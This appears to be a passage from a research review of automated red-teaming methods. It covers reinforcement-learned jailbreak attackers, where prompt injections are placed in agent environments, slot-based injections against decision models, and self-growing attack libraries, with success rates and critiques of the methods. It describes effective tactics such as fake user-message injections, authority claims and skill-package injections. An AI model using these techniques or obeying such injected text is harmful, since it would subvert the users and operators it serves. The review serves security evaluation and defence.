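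The two levels learn from separate decision processes. One step for the planner is a turn of the conversation, and its immediate reward is

R(answer) − R(message)

R is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the label "unsafe". The planner therefore earns the most reward when a harmless-looking message gets a harmful answer. Training also counts the expected rewards of later turns, so a harmless opening question can be rewarded if it helps a later turn succeed.

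One step for the writer is a single token. To decide which tokens deserve credit, the software scores the whole message:

G = R(answer) − R(message) + J(guide, message)

J is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guide and the message, and it rewards the writer for following the plan. The software then blanks out one token and calculates G again. If G falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the token gets a credit of 0.3 from that comparison. When either of two words is enough to make a sentence hostile, blanking out only one may not lower G. The software therefore also blanks out pairs, chosen from the few tokens that get the most attention in Llama Guard.

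This credit does not show what influenced the target, because the target never receives the shortened message. The software keeps the old answer and only recalculates the scores, so a token can get credit even if the target would have given the same answer without it.

The ablations used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and allowed five turns.

| Version of the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and writer both trained | 75.2% |
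| Only the writer trained | 47.0% |
| Only the planner trained | 40.7% |
| Trained writer without a planner | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

A trained writer did 16 points better with an untrained planner than with none, so part of the benefit came from receiving any guides, even from a planner that had not learned which ones work. Belaire and colleagues report that guides also help prevent mode collapse. The average distance between attacks was 0.55 without a planner, 0.85 with templates and 0.92 with free guides.

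A further test allowed 30 turns and showed the target the whole conversation. It compares a list with free text at the planning level.

| Target and source of requests | Template planner | Free planner | Writer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 96.0% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HarmBench | 89.1% | 86.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, WildBench | 72.0% | 78.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 43.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |

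On HarmBench requests, the planner limited to ten templates did no worse than the free planner against the Llama models, but the free planner scored 11.5 points higher against GPT-4o. The planners also differ in how they choose the topic, and the table has no margins of error, so the GPT-4o gap is only moderate evidence that the list of templates left out something useful.

The success rates may be too high because a conversation counts as a success if the guard flags any answer as unsafe, even one that does not address the original request. In one printed example, the final answer is about bullying, but the original request was about a different kind of harm.

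A tester can read the template planner's sequence of strategies from the log. The planner often began by asking for clarification and then used a persona. Belaire and colleagues don't report a success rate for each template. Even with those rates, a simple comparison would be biased because the planner chose templates to suit the conversation. The writer could in principle produce any text, including encodings, but the similarity reward discourages messages that are unlike their guide.

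### Separating place from content

An attacker can instead choose the location from a list and write the injection freely. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces three test environments for this, covering coding, office work and the tool-using tasks of AgentDojo. Across the three, the attacker can choose from 36 surfaces, such as a web page or a project's README file, and place the injection at the start, middle or end of each. Programs check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

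They first kept the injection's text constant and varied its location, counting only runs in which the agent read it. In the coding tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 followed injections in the project's README and to-do files 2.6 times as often as those in code or data files. It obeyed an instruction to list all files in 86% of cases when the instruction was in the README, and in 19% when it was in a code file. Most of the overall difference comes from two of the seven goals. An instruction to write a discriminatory selection function worked in 10% of cases in code files and never in the README.

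Position within a surface had a smaller effect. In the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end and 39.5% at the start, consistent with Debenedetti and colleagues' findings. In the coding tasks, the rates were nearly the same, at 13.0% and 12.6%.

The best surface for an attack also depends on the agent. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries, so a ranking of surfaces for one model does not carry over to another. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the fixed text in at most 2.6% of cases in any environment, so this test can show little about which surfaces they are most vulnerable to.

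Guo and colleagues then trained a small language model to attack GPT-4o in two stages. In the first, the model learned what to write, while software always chose the kind of surface with the best record in the training cases and put the injection at the end. In the second, the model also chose where to put the injection. They tested the attacker separately on goals and on user tasks absent from its training.

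| Text | Place | Success on new goals | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Random surface | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Fixed template | Simple rule | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Learned in the first stage | Simple rule | 62.7% | 81.8% |
| Learned in both stages | Chosen by the attacker | 59.1% | 80.3% |

On new goals, the better surface added 9 points and the learned text added another 28. On new tasks, the surface added 38 points and the text only 5. The split design allows controlled comparisons that measure each contribution separately. The researchers did not test the learned text on random surfaces, so nobody knows whether good text can make up for a bad surface.

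Letting the attacker choose the place brought no clear benefit over the rule. Across four reward settings and both kinds of test, its choice beat the rule twice, tied once and lost five times. The paper reports gains of 4.6 to 48.1 points from the second stage, but the baseline for those gains was an attacker that chose its own places and had never been rewarded for a good choice. With one attempt per case in the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4's choices succeeded 42% of the time and the rule's 53%.

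The free text mattered more when the researchers transferred the trained attacker to GPT-5.4. The attacker succeeded in a third of 30 test cases, while three fixed templates failed in every case, even when inserted in the same places. A successful injection imitated the start of a new message from the user and then restated the user's own task. The success can be attributed to the text as a whole, but the comparison does not show whether the imitation or the restated task was responsible.

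Surfaces missing from the list remain out of reach, as do attacks split across several surfaces, because each injection goes into a single place.

### Slots filled by a model

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attacks decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each. A company might use one to route complaints to the right department. The attacker tries to force one particular wrong answer and can only add text to the evidence.

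The Slot Attack builds the added text from four slots. The first makes the addition look like a separate section of the document, the second claims authority, the third states that the desired answer is correct, and the fourth tells the target model to give that answer. Each slot holds one of four tactics or stays empty, which allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A language model writes the words to fit the case.

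The search adds one part at a time and keeps the combinations that shift the probabilities most. It then swaps wording, removes unnecessary parts, and confirms any success with a new query. Each successful attack therefore comes with a short list of named parts.

The attack forced the chosen answer in 31.6% of attempts against JEV 1.14, the most resistant of seven models, and in 99.4% against GLiNER2.5, the least resistant. Nine fixed templates averaged between 6.3% and 33.1%, depending on the model. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's advantage over the templates comes from a combination of tailored wording, more queries and feedback from the probabilities.

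The slots show differences between successful attacks that can't be seen from a success rate alone. Against GLiNER2.5, 98% of successful attacks needed only one part, compared with 23% against a model called clef. Against JEV 1.14, 57% of successful attacks had no part that told the model what to answer, so a filter that checks only for commands might miss them.

Pruning can still mislead about the cause. Suppose the claim of authority and the stated answer are each enough for the attack to succeed. The attack still works when either one is removed, so the search may discard whichever it tests first and leave the other looking like the only cause. The shares also describe only successful attacks, so they don't measure how much adding each element raises the success rate.

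Birur and colleagues chose slots because free rewriting, as in PAIR, changes everything at once and leaves a successful attack "neither attributable nor reproducible". That claim is too strong, because a tester can save a free-text attack, delete a sentence and run it again. However, only slots allow the same comparison across hundreds of attacks.

The Slot Attack researchers did not test an attacker that writes freely with the same number of queries, so the effect of limiting the text to four kinds of part is unknown. Other work on the same type of model suggests that the slots leave out effective attacks. JevOut, a method the researchers discuss, inserts natural-sounding sentences without openly telling the model which answer to choose, and its developers reported success rates of 61% to 73%. The tasks and rules differ, so those rates cannot be compared with the Slot Attack's. The Slot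 Attack's software also has a fifth slot that rewrites the evidence, but the researchers disabled it in every reported run.

### Lists that grow

If a list leaves out good attacks, a model can look for additions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, began with four entries made by people: PAIR, ArtPrompt (which hides words in pictures made of characters), a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and a prompt by a jailbreaker known as Pliny. Their system extends this library in four steps:

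1. A language model called the proposer searches recent research papers and scores the attacks for novelty and likely success.
2. It selects attacks that the system can use and suggests others that combine ideas from several papers.
3. Another model writes each proposal as a program.
4. The software tries the program on a small set of harmful requests. If it succeeds less than 30% of the time, the model revises it. Programs that pass join the library.

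A separate model then chooses attacks for each request, guided by a record of what worked on similar ones.

The main text reports eight additions and the appendix lists thirteen, but Zhou and colleagues call only two of them novel. One rewrites the request with obscure cultural references, and the other hides it in a puzzle. The rest include role-play, appeals to authority and a published trick that puts the request in the past tense. The proposer mostly collected known ideas, which is still useful for keeping a list up to date.

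The additions improved the results only slightly. On 240 requests to Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded 82% of the time with the full library, 78% with only the proposed attacks and 75% with only the four human-made entries. The largest difference, 7 points, is about the same size as its margin of error. Used alone, the cultural references succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with 40% for ArtPrompt, 60% for PAIR and 63% for Pliny's prompt.

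The strongest combination in the system's records was Pliny's prompt with ArtPrompt, which had an 83% success rate. Both were in the library from the start, so the system with only human-made attacks could have used this pair, but it scored 75%. Choosing well from the list was therefore part of the difficulty. A test on GPT-4o supports this. The system succeeded on 69% of requests normally, 43% without its record of past results, and 12% when it picked attacks at random.

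The 30% test may also keep out useful entries, since Zhou and colleagues found that many good combinations included attacks that do poorly alone. A label in this library can leave the attack's method unclear. PAIR is itself a free-text attacker, so the entry "PAIR" identifies the program that wrote the text but not the trick it used.

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to find new ways of presenting injections in skills, the packages that Proteus also attacks. Over 50 rounds, a language model proposed changes in presentation and tested them on an undefended agent, keeping the harmful instruction or an equivalent one. It found three changes that worked well. The researchers compared these with a simple change of their own, translating the skill and its injection into Spanish or Japanese.

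The table counts a case as broken if any attack in the row worked in at least two-thirds of its runs. There were 43 cases.

| Attacks tried | No defence | Skills cleaned in advance | Skills filtered during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Original and translations | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Original and three discovered attacks | 35 | 13 | 7 |
| All of these | 35 | 17 | 8 |

The discovered attacks broke more cases than the translations in every column, but the comparison favours the discovered attacks. The researchers chose the 43 cases from a larger set of 139 because the discovered attacks had done well on them. The discovered attacks also gave the attacker three extra attempts, while the translations gave two. But the translations broke four cases with cleaned skills that no other attack broke, so the model-made addition did not replace the one made by people.

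Fujinuma and colleagues describe the attacks as changes in phrasing, but one of them also adds a fake general-purpose skill whose description makes the agent load it for any task. If this attack succeeds, readers can't tell from its name whether the wording or the extra skill caused the success. A growing list needs to separate place and content, just as a fixed one does, or its new labels will combine several causes.

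### When the text drifts from its label

All these designs assume that the label describes the text. An attacker that writes freely may ignore its instruction or add a second technique. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an attacker that receives one of 31 named techniques as "adaptable inspiration rather than a verbatim script". The log can record which technique the model received, but the model may have used another.

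Belaire and colleagues try to limit drift with the similarity term J. But embeddings mostly reflect topic, so a message about the right subject could score well without adopting the assigned persona. They did not report results for a version trained without J. In one conversation they print, the planner's instruction is to focus on a physical or emotional aspect of the topic, and the writer produces a vague appeal about self-awareness and confidence.

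The text in a slot may also not match the slot's label. In Birur and colleagues' annotated example, the text in the authority slot also warns of a penalty for choosing a different answer, which pressures the model much as a command would. An attack with an empty directive slot may therefore still tell the model what to do. This weakens the claim that about half of the successful attacks on the most robust models contain no instruction. Neither study reports how often the text matches its label.

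Drift usually makes a technique look less effective than it is. Suppose urgency raises the success rate of a calendar injection from 2% to 10%. A tester asks the writer to use urgency in a random half of the entries. The writer does so in 70% of that half, but also uses it in 20% of the other half. The first group succeeds 7.6% of the time and the second 3.6%. The measured lift is 4 points, half of the true effect:

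measured lift = (0.7 − 0.2) × 8 points = 4 points

To correct for this, the tester needs to know both shares, the 70% and the 20%. People or a second model could find them by identifying the techniques in each text without seeing the labels. Dividing the measured lift by the difference between the shares then recovers the 8 points, provided that urgency has the same effect everywhere and the instruction changes nothing else that matters.

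Mode collapse may make the problem worse, because the writer could write the same attack under every label. All the lifts would then be zero, even if the attack worked every time.

A tester can prevent this by rejecting every text that does not match its label, but this would also discard any attacks that are not on the list. The tester could instead run the mismatched texts, record them separately and use the successful ones as candidates for new list entries. Each candidate would still need a test with and without the supposed new technique.
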